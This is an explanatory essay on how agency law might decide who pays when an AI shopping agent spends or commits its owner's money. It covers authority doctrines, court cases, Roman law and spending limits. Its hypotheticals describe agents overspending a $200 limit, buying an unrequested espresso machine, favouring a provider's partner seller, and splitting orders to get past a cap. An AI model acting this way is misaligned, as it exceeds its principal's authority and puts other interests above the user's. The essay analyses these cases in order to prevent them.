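# When an AI agent should be able to spend or commit its principal's money

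## How one party's purchase can bind another's money

Agency law sets out when one person can create legal rights and duties for another. Commonly, someone orders goods on another person's behalf, the seller wants payment, and the person whose money is at stake may not have wanted the goods. Companies rely on these rules constantly because, as Singapore Law Watch's *Law of Agency* points out, a company can act only through people. Individuals rely on them when they send someone else to the shop. Software now does some of this buying too.

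Three parties take part. The principal is the person or firm for whom the agent acts and whose money is at stake. The agent does the buying. The merchant is the third party, who sells to the agent and wants the principal to pay. In the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency rests on consent and control: both sides agree that one will act for the other, and the principal keeps the right to direct what the agent does. (The institute is a body of American judges, lawyers and professors. Its Restatements set out judge-made law as numbered rules, and American courts often follow them.)

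An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as making purchases, for a principal. The provider is the company that supplies and runs it. Calling the software an "agent" does not make it one in law. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, states that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as a go-between.

### Three questions about one purchase

When people ask who pays for a mistake, they tend to combine three questions that can have different answers: whether the principal must pay the merchant, whether the principal may recover the money from the agent, and whether the agent is liable to the merchant.

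Suppose a restaurant owner introduces a cook to a fishmonger as the restaurant's buyer, and privately tells the cook to spend no more than $300 a day. The cook orders $500 of fish on account from the fishmonger, who doesn't know about the limit. The owner owes the fishmonger the full $500, because under the general rule of apparent authority, as described in DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, a private restriction has no effect against a merchant whom the principal led to believe otherwise. The cook, however, had a duty to the owner to stay within the limit, and must make good any loss caused by exceeding it. If the restaurant sold all the fish at a profit, there may be no loss to recover, even though the cook overspent by $200.

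If the owner had never spoken to the fishmonger and the cook had merely claimed to be buying for the restaurant, the owner would owe nothing on the $500 order unless the owner later accepted the deal. Agents cannot give themselves authority by asserting it. The fishmonger would have to claim against the cook instead. Anyone who makes a contract in another's name implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so, and is liable to the merchant if they don't. Lawyers call this promise the warranty of authority. The Florida District Court of Appeal relied on it in 1970 to revive a claim against a thoroughbred council that was described in the case papers as acting for the State Racing Commission. The one exception is an agent who in good faith discloses every fact bearing on the authority and leaves the merchant to judge. According to Woodward, in *The Law of Quasi Contracts*, that agent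 makes no such promise.

A fishmonger who sells to a cook buying for an employer has chosen to deal with the cook, which separates this area from the law on accidents. Rasmusen (2004) notes that economists had already studied the agent who injures a third party, and turns instead to the agent who makes a mistaken contract. A pedestrian hit by a delivery van had no chance to check the driver's instructions, but a merchant can telephone the principal, though this takes time and can lose business. Much of the argument over who should pay is about when a merchant ought to make that call.

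An AI agent has no money and cannot be sued. An owner or merchant who would have sued the cook must instead sue someone else, such as the provider, or bear the loss.

### Spending and committing

An agent can cost its principal money by spending, which means paying from money at hand, or by committing, which means taking on an obligation such as a debt, a subscription or a set of contract terms. A servant sent to market with ten coins can waste at most ten coins, but if the butcher and the tailor let him buy on his master's account, he can run up debts that nobody has counted until the bills arrive. In older cases, "pledging credit" means buying now on the promise that someone else, such as a husband or master, will pay later.

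Payment cards can make it hard to tell spending money from committing it. A merchant who takes a credit card gets paid much as if the customer had used cash, but the cardholder takes on a new debt to the bank. So a debit card on an account that holds $300, with no overdraft, lets an agent spend up to $300, while a credit card with a $5,000 line lets it commit the principal to $5,000 of debt, whatever the principal has in savings. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports advice from Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-checking company Nametag, to give an AI agent its own checking account with a limited balance. Painter's reason is that banks view purchases by an AI agent as the responsibility of the customer who authorized it to act. Painter has a business interest in people worrying about this, but the advice is sound, since the agent, like the servant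 with ten coins, can then spend only what it has been given.

A low balance does not prevent every commitment, though. Say an agent signs its principal up for a service at $15 a month with a twelve-month minimum, for a total obligation of $180. If the account runs out of money in the third month, the service can still demand the rest from the principal, provided the agent had the power to bind the principal. Other commitments involve no payment by the agent. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse, the technology company's personal AI agent, can fill out forms and negotiate for its user, and gives the sale of a car as one example. An agent that agreed to a bad price for the car would cost its principal money without making a payment.

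### Four ways to bind a principal

An agent has actual authority to bind the principal by an act when the agent reasonably believes, from the principal's words or conduct, that the principal wants the agent to do it. This authority can be express or implied.

Apparent authority is an agent's power to bind the principal when the principal has led the merchant to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. It can exist even if the principal gave none.

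Necessaries are goods and services suited to a household's needs and means. The law may require a person to pay for them even if that person did not expressly consent to the purchase. The standard historical case is a wife who bought food and clothing on her husband's credit. What counted as necessary depended on how the family lived.

Ratification is a principal's later acceptance of an unauthorized act, and it makes the act as binding as if the principal had authorized it from the start. In *Ratification*, DeMott describes it as unilateral, meaning the principal's assent is enough without the merchant agreeing a second time.

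Actual and apparent authority are easy to confuse because both rest on a reasonable belief that traces back to something the principal did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority depends on the agent's belief, while apparent authority depends on the merchant's. The rule on necessaries can apply without either belief, since it depends on the goods and the household. A related doctrine, agency of necessity, gives someone the power to act for another in an emergency when there is no way to get instructions.

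The rule that applies also affects whether the principal can claim against the agent afterwards. A principal who has to pay because of apparent authority can still claim against the agent for overstepping, but one who ratifies the deal generally gives up that claim. Singapore Law Watch describes a possible exception where the principal had little choice but to ratify, for instance because refusing the deal would have badly damaged the principal's business reputation.

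### Why so much of this law comes from households

For centuries, one person in a household controlled the money while others did the buying. In England, a married woman could not, as a rule, make contracts in her own name until Parliament changed the law in the nineteenth century, yet she ordered the family's food and clothes, and servants and children shopped for the household too. Roman slaves could not legally own anything, but many bought, sold and even ran businesses for their masters. These purchases were frequent and often on credit, and shopkeepers could not check each one with the head of the household. When a bill went unpaid, the person who had placed the order often had too little to be worth suing, so shopkeepers looked to the head of the household for payment, and courts had to decide case by case when he or she owed it. An AI agent with a stored card also shops often and owns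 nothing, so these old cases are worth revisiting.

### What AI agents can buy in late 2026

AI agents can now complete ordinary online purchases, from groceries to travel, at many shops. Meta's agent Muse became available in the United States on September 8, 2026. Meta's chief executive told analysts on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the agent, that shopping was its most common use, and that the average purchase came to more than $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Meta had to work with the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week.

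Muse pays through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. At the more than a million businesses that accept Link, Muse uses a payment method the user has saved in the wallet. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card for the purchase the user approved. On September 28, Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online stores, opened its checkout to agents in the shopper's browser. According to News Wire's *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (2026), such an agent can change the delivery address, apply a discount code and place the order once the shopper agrees, but it cannot change the order's contents at checkout or enter a new card number.

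Merchants disagree about whether to accept AI agents as customers. Amazon began blocking Muse on September 21, calling it an "unauthorized AI agent" in a notice, while its own assistant can buy essential products for shoppers in Canada, according to MobileSyrup's *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (2026). The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, but the fashion group Tapestry doesn't let them use its own checkout, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

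Most of these products still ask for the user's approval before buying. When Muse reached the United Kingdom in November, Meta said that users must approve each purchase, even if they have already linked a shop or stored a card, as GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports. One reason is legal. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that under a model law in force in nearly every American state, a person may be able to undo an automated purchase if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct a mistake. Another may be that shoppers are wary. In *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, Sataua (2026) cites a survey by the fashion publication Vogue Business in which only 31% of respondents would let an AI agent do their shopping.

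A user who sees a total of $212 and approves it has plainly authorized a payment of $212, though they may not have read the terms behind it. Disputes are harder to settle when the user gives a standing instruction and the agent buys without asking each time. Payment protocols, the technical standards for agents' purchases, can record the instruction, but someone still has to decide what it covered.

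### Four test purchases

An owner tells an AI agent to keep the house in groceries for at most $200 a week, and stores a card with a $5,000 credit line. The owner does not ask to approve each order. The card would therefore cover twenty-five weeks of the grocery budget in one afternoon. Over the following months the agent makes four purchases, each in a different week:

1. It buys $180 of groceries.
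2. It buys $260 of groceries.
3. It buys a $900 espresso machine from a merchant who saw only a valid card.
4. It pays $400 for an emergency boiler repair while the owner is on a flight.

The $180 order is for groceries and within the limit the owner set. The $260 order is also for groceries but exceeds the limit by $60. The espresso machine is not groceries, but the merchant who sold it did not know about the instruction. The owner never mentioned the boiler and could not answer a message from the plane. The purchases total $1,740, and the card has enough credit to cover them.

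## Whether software can be an agent in law

Lawyers describe an AI agent's purchase in three ways. On the tool view, software is an instrument and its order is the user's own act, just as a typed letter is the typist's. On the analogy view, software is not an agent, but courts should apply the rules of agency law to it by analogy. On the legal-status view, software should become a legal person of some kind, able to own money and be liable for its mistakes. The choice of view matters a good deal for the espresso machine but not for the $180 of groceries, which the owner must pay for under all three views.

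### Software as a tool

Most existing law treats software as a tool of the person using it. The American Law Institute wrote in a comment to section 1.04 of its Restatement that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, reports an apparent consensus behind that conclusion but has two reservations. The words "at present" leave room for a different rule as the technology changes, and the institute cited only one article in support and omitted earlier writers who disagreed. Fischer, for instance, argued in 1997 that if a principal uses a computer just as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike.

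American statute law reaches a similar result. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, the model law that may let a person undo a mistaken automated purchase, also covers whose act such a purchase is. Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, which can be proved by any means, including evidence that a security procedure such as a password check worked. The drafters' commentary adds that a person's acts include those of an "electronic agent", which it describes as a tool. Section 14 addresses intention by allowing a buyer's program and a merchant's program to form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did. Without that section, a buyer could argue that nobody had agreed to anything.

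The term "electronic agent" is misleading, because meeting the definition gives a program no rights or duties. The drafters assumed that programs could act only within their preset programming, but they foresaw software that learns from experience and suggested that courts could interpret the definition to take account of it.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024 for international contracts, including those that use AI and those between machines (UN Information Service, 2024). The model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent this attribution.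 Other rules determine the legal consequences of attribution. Under article 8, for example, the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

### Two businesses that tried to disown a program's work

Courts have had few chances to apply these ideas to software that surprised its developers or users. The best-known judgment is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a trading firm whose program bought and sold on it. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems cut the exchange off from outside market prices, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at around 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

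Quoine relied on unilateral mistake, the doctrine that lets one side out of a contract when it was mistaken about a term and the other side knew. But programs had made the trades, and no human on either side knew of them at the time. The majority therefore looked at the programmer's state of mind, because an algorithm generally does only what its programmer set it to do, as RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* gives the test as whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and whether they acted to take advantage of that mistake. Anything the programmer learned between writing the code and the trade also counted.

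Quoine lost because B2C2's programmer had no actual knowledge of a mistake and the court regarded the error as one about how the platform worked, which the doctrine does not cover, according to the Asia Law Network. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

The majority's test suits deterministic algorithms, which *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* defines as those that produce the same output from the same inputs. AI agents, by contrast, can respond to the same prompt with different actions on different days, as *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, points out. Nobody wrote code about the owner's espresso machine, so a search for what the programmer knew about it would find nothing, and Mance's question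 would be easier to answer.

Moffatt v Air Canada (2024) was a small claims case about a chatbot's mistake. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, that a passenger could apply for the bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the discount. Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) recounts that the tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt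 about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

Air Canada's argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a human clerk, because an employer is normally liable for what its clerks tell customers. But the tribunal treated the case as one about a careless false statement, so it did not have to decide whether a chatbot can make a contract, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Both cases also concern businesses and the software they ran, not a shopper's own software buying something the shopper had not asked for.

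### A legal status for software

Chopra and White, in a 2011 book on artificial agents, concluded that as software became more independent, the law would have to accept it as a legal person. Goldstein and Salib made a related case in 2025 for future systems with general, human-like abilities. Companies are the obvious precedent, since they can own property and be sued despite having no mind or body.

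Legal personhood for software would appeal to merchants because it could give them a fund to claim against. If the agent that bought the espresso machine had $1,000 of its own, the merchant could recover the $900 from it when the owner refused to pay. But someone would have to supply the $1,000, and a provider who did so might then disclaim liability for anything above it. Desai and Riedl warn that personhood for software could bring such liability shields and erode accountability. Oliver, a philosopher whom Kolt quotes, finds it ironic that a program built to care about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, since agency law exists to solve such conflicts. Compulsory insurance in the provider's name would give merchants much the same fund. For purchases, then, the case for personhood is weak.

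### The argument from servants, wives and slaves

The analogy view has more to be said for it. Its argument runs:

1. When an agent oversteps, agency law divides the loss between a principal and a merchant, neither of whom caused it.
2. That division does not depend on whether the agent could make contracts or be sued in their own right.
3. An AI agent stands where the servant or the wife once stood. It chooses what to buy, with someone else's money, from a merchant who cannot see its instructions.

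It follows that the same rules should decide who pays when an AI agent oversteps.

The law has long allowed people to act as agents even when they lacked the legal capacity to contract for themselves. Roman slaves could bind their masters in some dealings, and Joseph Story, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in his 1839 treatise on agency that monks, children, married women, outlaws and serfs could all act as agents. The modern Restatement keeps the rule: almost anyone can bind a principal, and the agent's own capacity matters only to the agent's own liability. This makes sense because an authorized contract is between the principal and the merchant, not the agent. If a parent sends a fifteen-year-old to buy paint, the purchase binds the parent, though the teenager could cancel most contracts made on their own account.

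All of these agents were human, however, so while the history shows that an agent doesn't need full legal rights, it can't show that an agent doesn't need a mind. How much this matters depends on the legal rule. Actual authority depends on the agent's own belief, and Kolt notes that determining what an AI agent "believes" is difficult and controversial. Apparent authority doesn't depend on the agent's belief, so it can apply whatever goes on inside the agent.

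Few recent writers fully accept the argument. Kolt uses agency law to identify problems and sets aside whether it applies directly to AI agents. Desai and Riedl would use it "only by analogy", as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet when engineers design the software. They mostly object to the claim that an AI agent is in the same position as a servant was.

### Where an AI agent differs from a servant

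Agency rests on consent, and software cannot consent. Desai and Riedl conclude that agency law therefore cannot explain the relationship between a user and a program. They are right about the agent's duties. A cook who agrees to buy fish for a restaurant takes on duties of loyalty and care by agreeing, which a program cannot do. The agent's consent matters less to a merchant's claim against the program's owner, because that claim depends on what the owner said or did. A Roman master, for example, could send a slave to market without asking whether the slave agreed.

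Software also has no assets, so an AI agent that spends $260 on a $200 grocery budget cannot repay the extra $60, as a cook would have to. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives this as one reason an AI agent cannot even be a subagent (someone an agent appoints to do part of the work), since a subagent must be personally liable to the principal. But the rules of agency routinely covered servants, wives and slaves, who seldom had enough money to be worth suing either.

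Those agents had something to lose. A servant who padded the butcher's bill risked dismissal, and a slave risked far worse. Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling agents may not work on AI. Software does not, by default, want money or fear losing it, so rewards and penalties don't motivate it. Monitoring is hard when an agent works faster than people can follow. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through lack of competence, which better incentives would not fix. These differences weaken the comparison with servants. One reason to make a master pay the butcher is that the master chose the servant and could keep the servant honest. The owner of an AI agent can choose it, restrict it or stop using it, but can't deter it with threats.

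Desai and Riedl think Kolt is wrong about how to control AI agents. They argue that the threat of punishment is unnecessary if the software is unable to do what is forbidden. They rely on application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of requests that one program will accept from another. An agent that buys blueberries through a shop's API can do only what the API allows, and it needs the seller's cooperation. They also complain that Kolt concentrates on harm to principals and neglects merchants. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure, but they argue that card networks, online shops and better training of AI models can deal with most of the danger.

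They have the stronger argument on spending limits. A card capped at $200 a week would have stopped the $260 grocery order even if the agent felt no loyalty or fear. But they expect too much of APIs. OpenAI's Operator, which Kolt describes, was already shopping in January 2025 by typing and clicking in a browser as a person would. An API that checks that an order is complete and the card is valid also cannot check whether the owner wanted an espresso machine.

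Scale is a harder problem for the analogy. A careless cook harms one restaurant, whereas a provider can run the same AI system for millions of people. If a flaw makes an agent overspend by $60 in each of 100,000 households, the total is $6 million, yet no household has lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer. Each household and merchant may be blameless, as the argument assumes, but the provider could have found the flaw and fixed it for everyone. A rule that divides the loss only between household and merchant leaves out the party best placed to prevent it. Kolt would allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it, and the provider will often be better able than the household to do both.

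The provider also influences each purchase. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes a chain in which one company trains the model, another may host it, a developer adds instructions and the user's request comes last. Where a developer's instructions conflict with the user's on safety or security, the developer's prevail. The same arrangement can serve the provider's commercial interests. In an example from Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent might also take a bribe from a seller, but the seller would not usually have written the agent's instructions.

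These writers disagree about how to handle an agent with divided loyalties. Desai and Riedl would make loyalty to the user part of how companies train their models. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that undivided loyalty is impossible without removing safeguards, because an agent that obeyed only its user would also carry out illegal orders. Kolt would have AI agents serve a wider range of interests in society rather than only the user's. The disagreement is smaller for an ordinary purchase, because no plausible account of society's interests requires a shopper to pay $25 extra for the sake of the provider's deal.

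*Agents Aren't Agents* proposes treating the provider as the legal agent, fully responsible for what its software does. Much of the analogy would then hold, because a provider can consent, owns assets and has reason to fear a lawsuit. The paper concedes, however, that providers write the terms of service and can use them to limit their duties and liability.

### Purchases outside the instructions

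The tool view stops an owner from keeping an agent's good bargains and disowning the bad ones as malfunctions. Desai and Riedl point out that merchants could never rely on agents if principals had that choice. The tool view also avoids a problem that Chesterman, quoted by Kolt, finds in agency law. A principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority, so agency law would release the user just where the software is least predictable. It would also assume that the AI system can bear responsibility, which it cannot.

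But the tool view gives little weight to the owner's instructions, because a tool has no instructions to exceed. If everything the agent does is the owner's act, the owner owes all $1,740 for the four test purchases, and the $200 limit is no defense against a merchant who didn't know about it. UNCITRAL's article 7 attributes an action to the person who uses the system "for that purpose", so an owner could try to argue that they used the agent only for groceries, never for kitchen equipment. A court might well answer that the espresso machine was merely an unexpected outcome. The rules on mistake and unexpected actions wouldn't help the owner much either, because they depend on what the other side knew or should have known, and this merchant saw a valid card and an ordinary order.

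The boiler repair was as far outside the instructions as the espresso machine, but most owners would have wanted it done. Under the tool view, the owner pays for both. To distinguish them, a court would have to consider what the owner had allowed, what each merchant had reason to believe, and whether there was an emergency. Agency law already has rules for each of these questions.

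## Actual authority: what the principal has allowed

A court deciding whether the owner must pay for one of the four test purchases would normally start with what the owner told the agent. Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, when it acts, that the principal wants, so the owner can't narrow the instruction after seeing the bill.

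Express authority is the power to do what the principal specifically told the agent to do. Implied authority is the power to do whatever else the job requires or normally involves. Section 2.02 describes these acts as "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency*, an agent told to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's account but not a gaming system. A 2003 draft from UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that prepares uniform rules of private law, similarly gives an agent authority for every act necessary in the circumstances to achieve the purpose.

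In the $180 grocery order, the owner expressly authorized the food, and implied authority covers unmentioned details such as the brand, the sales tax and an ordinary delivery fee. Implied authority probably doesn't cover a year's membership of the shop's delivery club, even if the membership would save the owner money, because the agent can buy the week's food without it.

### Terms and conditions

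An agent buying online almost always has to accept the seller's terms, which may include an arbitration clause or a charge for returns. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a dispute over shingles whose packaging was printed with contract terms. The homeowners' roofers had ordered, opened and installed the shingles, but the homeowners denied that the terms bound them. The court held that the homeowners were bound, because the roofers' authority to buy and install the shingles included authority to accept the terms of sale.

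However, implied authority doesn't cover every term. One of the Restatement's examples, which Open Casebook reproduces, concerns a photographer's business manager who may endorse and deposit checks, and understands from the photographer that this is all she may do. A magazine sends a check with a notice on the back that endorsing it releases all claims against the magazine. The manager has no actual authority to give up the photographer's claims, because she doesn't believe she has it. By the same reasoning, an AI agent buying groceries could accept the shop's usual returns policy, but not a clause waiving the owner's claim over last month's spoiled delivery.

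### Vague instructions

Under Section 2.02, if an instruction is unclear but the agent knows what the principal means by it, that meaning governs. For example, if the owner has always counted wine as groceries and the agent has the order history, an instruction to buy groceries covers wine. If the agent doesn't know what the principal means, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean, given the context and the agent's duty to the principal. Because of that duty, the agent can't adopt a reading that suits only itself, or a provider with a deal to promote one brand.

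An AI agent's "beliefs" are a problem for actual authority, as Kolt pointed out, but a court can apply the second step without them. It could ask how a careful human assistant with the same messages, settings and order history would have understood the request. The law firm FBT Gibbons expects this to be difficult, arguing that a court can compare a human agent's inference with industry practice and shared commercial context, whereas an AI system's inference may come from ranking logic or a statistical model. That seems to overstate the difficulty, because the court has to judge whether the reading was reasonable, and it can often do so without knowing how the model arrived at it.

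In the firm's own, more worrying example, an office manager tells an agent to reorder the usual printer toner. The usual toner is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from an unfamiliar merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. "Usual" might mean the last cartridge bought, the one bought most often, or whatever the approved supplier sells. If the office is about to run out, it is probably reasonable to read the instruction as allowing a compatible substitute. The overnight charge is harder to justify if the office has a spare cartridge and the agent has the stock list.

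When an instruction has two reasonable readings, the principal generally bears the loss. The leading case is *Ireland v. Livingston*, which the House of Lords decided in 1872. Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to a firm in Mauritius to order 500 tons of sugar, adding that fifty tons more or less would not matter if it helped the firm find a suitable ship. The firm sent about 400 tons in one ship, and Livingston refused it. He had meant a single cargo of roughly 500 tons, but the firm thought it could use more than one ship. The judges found the letter ambiguous and the firm's reading reasonable, so Livingston had to take the sugar.

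American courts adopted the rule. The court in *Kinnear v. Powell*, a dispute over cargo, explained that a principal cannot disown an act when the agent chose a permissible reading of the instructions in good faith. The Supreme Court of Colorado (1935) added that the principal cannot shift the resulting loss to the agent. According to an early ruling in the Federal Cases, a collection of American decisions, an agent with clear orders must follow them strictly or refuse to act, but a court reads ambiguous orders against the person who gave them. This divides the risk fairly, since the principal could have worded the orders more clearly.

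Livingston's agents could not easily have asked what he meant, because a letter from Mauritius took weeks. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), the English judge Robert Goff suggested that an agent who can see that a document is ambiguous may need to get it clarified before acting, if there is time. Goff had modern communications in mind, and an AI agent can message its owner in seconds. If it guesses when it could easily have asked, it is harder to argue that it read its instructions reasonably.

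### The $260 order

"At most $200 a week" is a positive order. Nobody could reasonably read it to allow $260, so the agent had no actual authority for the second test purchase, even though every item was food. Riedl and Desai describe a similar case in which a principal allows up to $100 for overnight mail and the agent spends $150. They conclude that if the extra spending was outside the agent's authority, the agent would have to pay the $50 difference. Whether the grocer can still collect the full $260 depends on apparent authority.

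If the owner had said "about $200", the answer would be less certain. An order of $215 would be within the instruction on almost any reading. An order of $260 would be 30% over, and a court might ask whether prices had risen or guests were coming.

Sometimes the owner sets no spending limit. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. They suggest that a request for groceries implies an instruction to get them at the best price, but point out that after an outbreak of bird flu the agent has to weigh a high price against going without a staple. A person sent to the shop would probably call the owner or come home without the eggs. Paying $31.43 seems unreasonable unless the owner had made clear that the eggs mattered more than the price.

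### Permissions in software

Software can check whether an order is under $200, but FBT Gibbons warns against treating a passed check as proof of authority. A system may record that a user allowed up to $500 for office supplies, but that record doesn't show whether the user also allowed a new brand, a bundled subscription or express shipping. Similarly, the grocery owner's card would accept a $5,000 payment that the owner never authorized.

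An agent's actual authority can also exceed what the app permits. Suppose the owner sets a $200 limit in the app and then writes to the agent, "Eight people are coming on Saturday, so spend up to $350 this week." The agent now has actual authority to spend $350, though the app will stop it at $200. The setting is good evidence of what the principal wanted, but the message is evidence too.

Actual authority can end even if the agent's settings don't change. Under the American Law Institute's rules, it ends when the principal revokes it and the agent has notice, or when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If an agent can see from its owner's calendar that they will be abroad for a month, it should probably stop ordering their groceries. The principal's death also ends actual authority, but only once the agent has notice of it. An AI agent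 with a stored card could keep ordering food for months after its owner dies, so a standing instruction should have an end date.

### What a Roman master owed

Roman law gave merchants several claims against the head of a household, and the amount they could recover depended on how far he had agreed to the dealing. Gaius explains each claim in *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, a second-century textbook.

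In Roman law, a master who had told a slave to make a deal owed the whole debt, because the merchant had relied on the master's credit rather than the slave's. If the master had appointed someone to run a shop or captain a ship, he also owed the whole of any debt that arose from that business. The appointment limited what he was liable for, so jurists held that a captain appointed to carry vegetables or hemp did not bind the owner by agreeing to carry marble.

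If the master had not agreed to the deal, his liability was capped. Many slaves and sons managed a fund called a *peculium*, which they could trade with although it legally belonged to the head of the household. Their creditors could claim up to the value of the fund, after the master had deducted anything the slave or son owed him. The master also owed the full amount of anything spent for his benefit. A single edict in *The Digest or Pandects*, translated by Scott (1932), provides for claims based on the fund, on the benefit and on the master's order.

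Gaius gives the example of a slave who borrows 10,000 sesterces, pays 5,000 to one of the master's creditors and spends the rest on something else. The master owes the first 5,000 because he benefited from it. He owes the other 5,000 only as far as the fund will cover it. If the fund held 3,000 and the slave owed the master 1,000, 2,000 would be left for the lender, who would recover 7,000 in all and lose 3,000.

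A master who knew that the slave was trading with the fund lost the right to deduct what he was owed before other creditors were paid. Suppose the business had 6,000 sesterces in stock and takings, and owed 4,000 to the master and 8,000 to merchants. The master and the merchants would each receive half of what they were owed, so the merchants would get 4,000. If the master could take his 4,000 first, the merchants would get only 2,000.

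Under these rules, the grocery agent looks like an appointed manager. The owner chose it, gave it a job and stored a card for it to use, so the owner would owe the grocer without a cap. Buying the espresso machine falls outside that job, so its seller could claim only against a fund, if there was one, or for a benefit the owner had received. Gaius counts repairs to a collapsing house as a benefit to the master, which would support a claim by whoever fixed the boiler. He also counts grain for the household's slaves, so an owner whose family ate the $260 of groceries might have to pay the full amount.

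A master could limit a manager's powers by posting a notice. It had to be written in plain letters, in Greek or Latin depending on the place, and posted in front of the shop where it could be read from the ground. The jurists rejected the excuses of customers who claimed not to have seen it or to be unable to read. But if rain or age made the notice illegible, the master was liable for the debt as though he had never posted it. He was usually liable even if the manager had taken the notice down to deceive customers. A master who kept changing his mind about whom the manager could deal with was liable to everyone.

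These details place each duty on the party best able to perform it. The master had to publish the limit and keep it visible, and the customer then had to read it. The grocery owner gave the $200 limit only in a private instruction. Payment protocols for AI agents can now attach such a limit to a purchase so that the merchant sees it.

### A digital peculium

The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, in *The Laws of Robots* (2013), took up the idea of a "digital peculium" for robots and software agents, modelled on the fund a Roman master let a slave manage. The agent would trade with a fund, and the owner's liability for its contracts would be limited to the amount in the fund. Owners could then use such agents without risking ruin, and the people dealing with them would know that some money was set aside to meet the agents' obligations. The software would not have to be a legal person, since Roman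 slaves were not legal persons either.

If a prepaid account doesn't cover a debt, the merchant can still pursue the owner for the rest. A digital peculium would prevent this by limiting the owner's liability to the money set aside. That would require legislation, or at least the merchant's agreement, because an owner cannot limit a debt to someone else just by setting money aside.

There is good reason to doubt the proposal, because it adopts the Roman cap without its restrictions. Under Roman law, a master who ordered a deal or appointed a manager was liable for the full amount, and most people who set up a shopping agent have done one or the other. A general cap would protect owners more than Roman law did, and it would encourage them to put only $50 behind an agent that makes $5,000 commitments. Desai and Riedl's worry about liability shields also applies to the cap.

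The fund was also awkward for creditors, who had to prove that a peculium existed and was large enough. Gaius remarks that nobody who could recover the whole debt another way would be foolish enough to take on that trouble. Software could remove much of this difficulty by showing the merchant the balance and reserving the price. But many slaves had a motive to be careful with the fund because they hoped to buy their freedom with it, and software could not give an AI agent that motive. The digital peculium makes most sense for businesses whose agents deal with each other and can check each other's funds. A household can get most of the benefit from a small prepaid balance and a ban on long contracts.

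### Kinds of spending limit

An owner who does not want to rely on a court's reading of an instruction can build limits into the software. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang et al., 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, distinguishes limits on a single transaction from limits that depend on earlier ones, such as a cap on total spending or on the rate of payments. Enforcing the second kind requires a reliable record of what the agent has already spent. The common limits would apply to the grocery agent as follows.

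| Limit | Example | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Per purchase | $200 an order | Any number of $200 orders |
| Cumulative | $200 in any seven days | $200 spent on something unwanted |
| Category | Food only | Far too much food |
| Payee | Two named supermarkets | An espresso machine sold by one of them |
| Time | Weekdays, until June 30 | Anything bought on a weekday before July |
| Number | Two orders a week | One enormous order |

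A per-purchase cap is easy to understand, but an agent can easily get around it by splitting a large purchase into smaller ones. If each order is capped at $200, the agent can still buy $900 of groceries by placing five orders of $180. It may do this without trying to evade the cap, simply by trying smaller orders after a large one was refused. A cumulative cap of $200 a week would allow the first $180 order but block the second, which would bring the total to $360. Limiting the number of orders also helps when combined with the per-purchase cap. For example, an agent limited to two orders of up to $200 each cannot spend more than $400.

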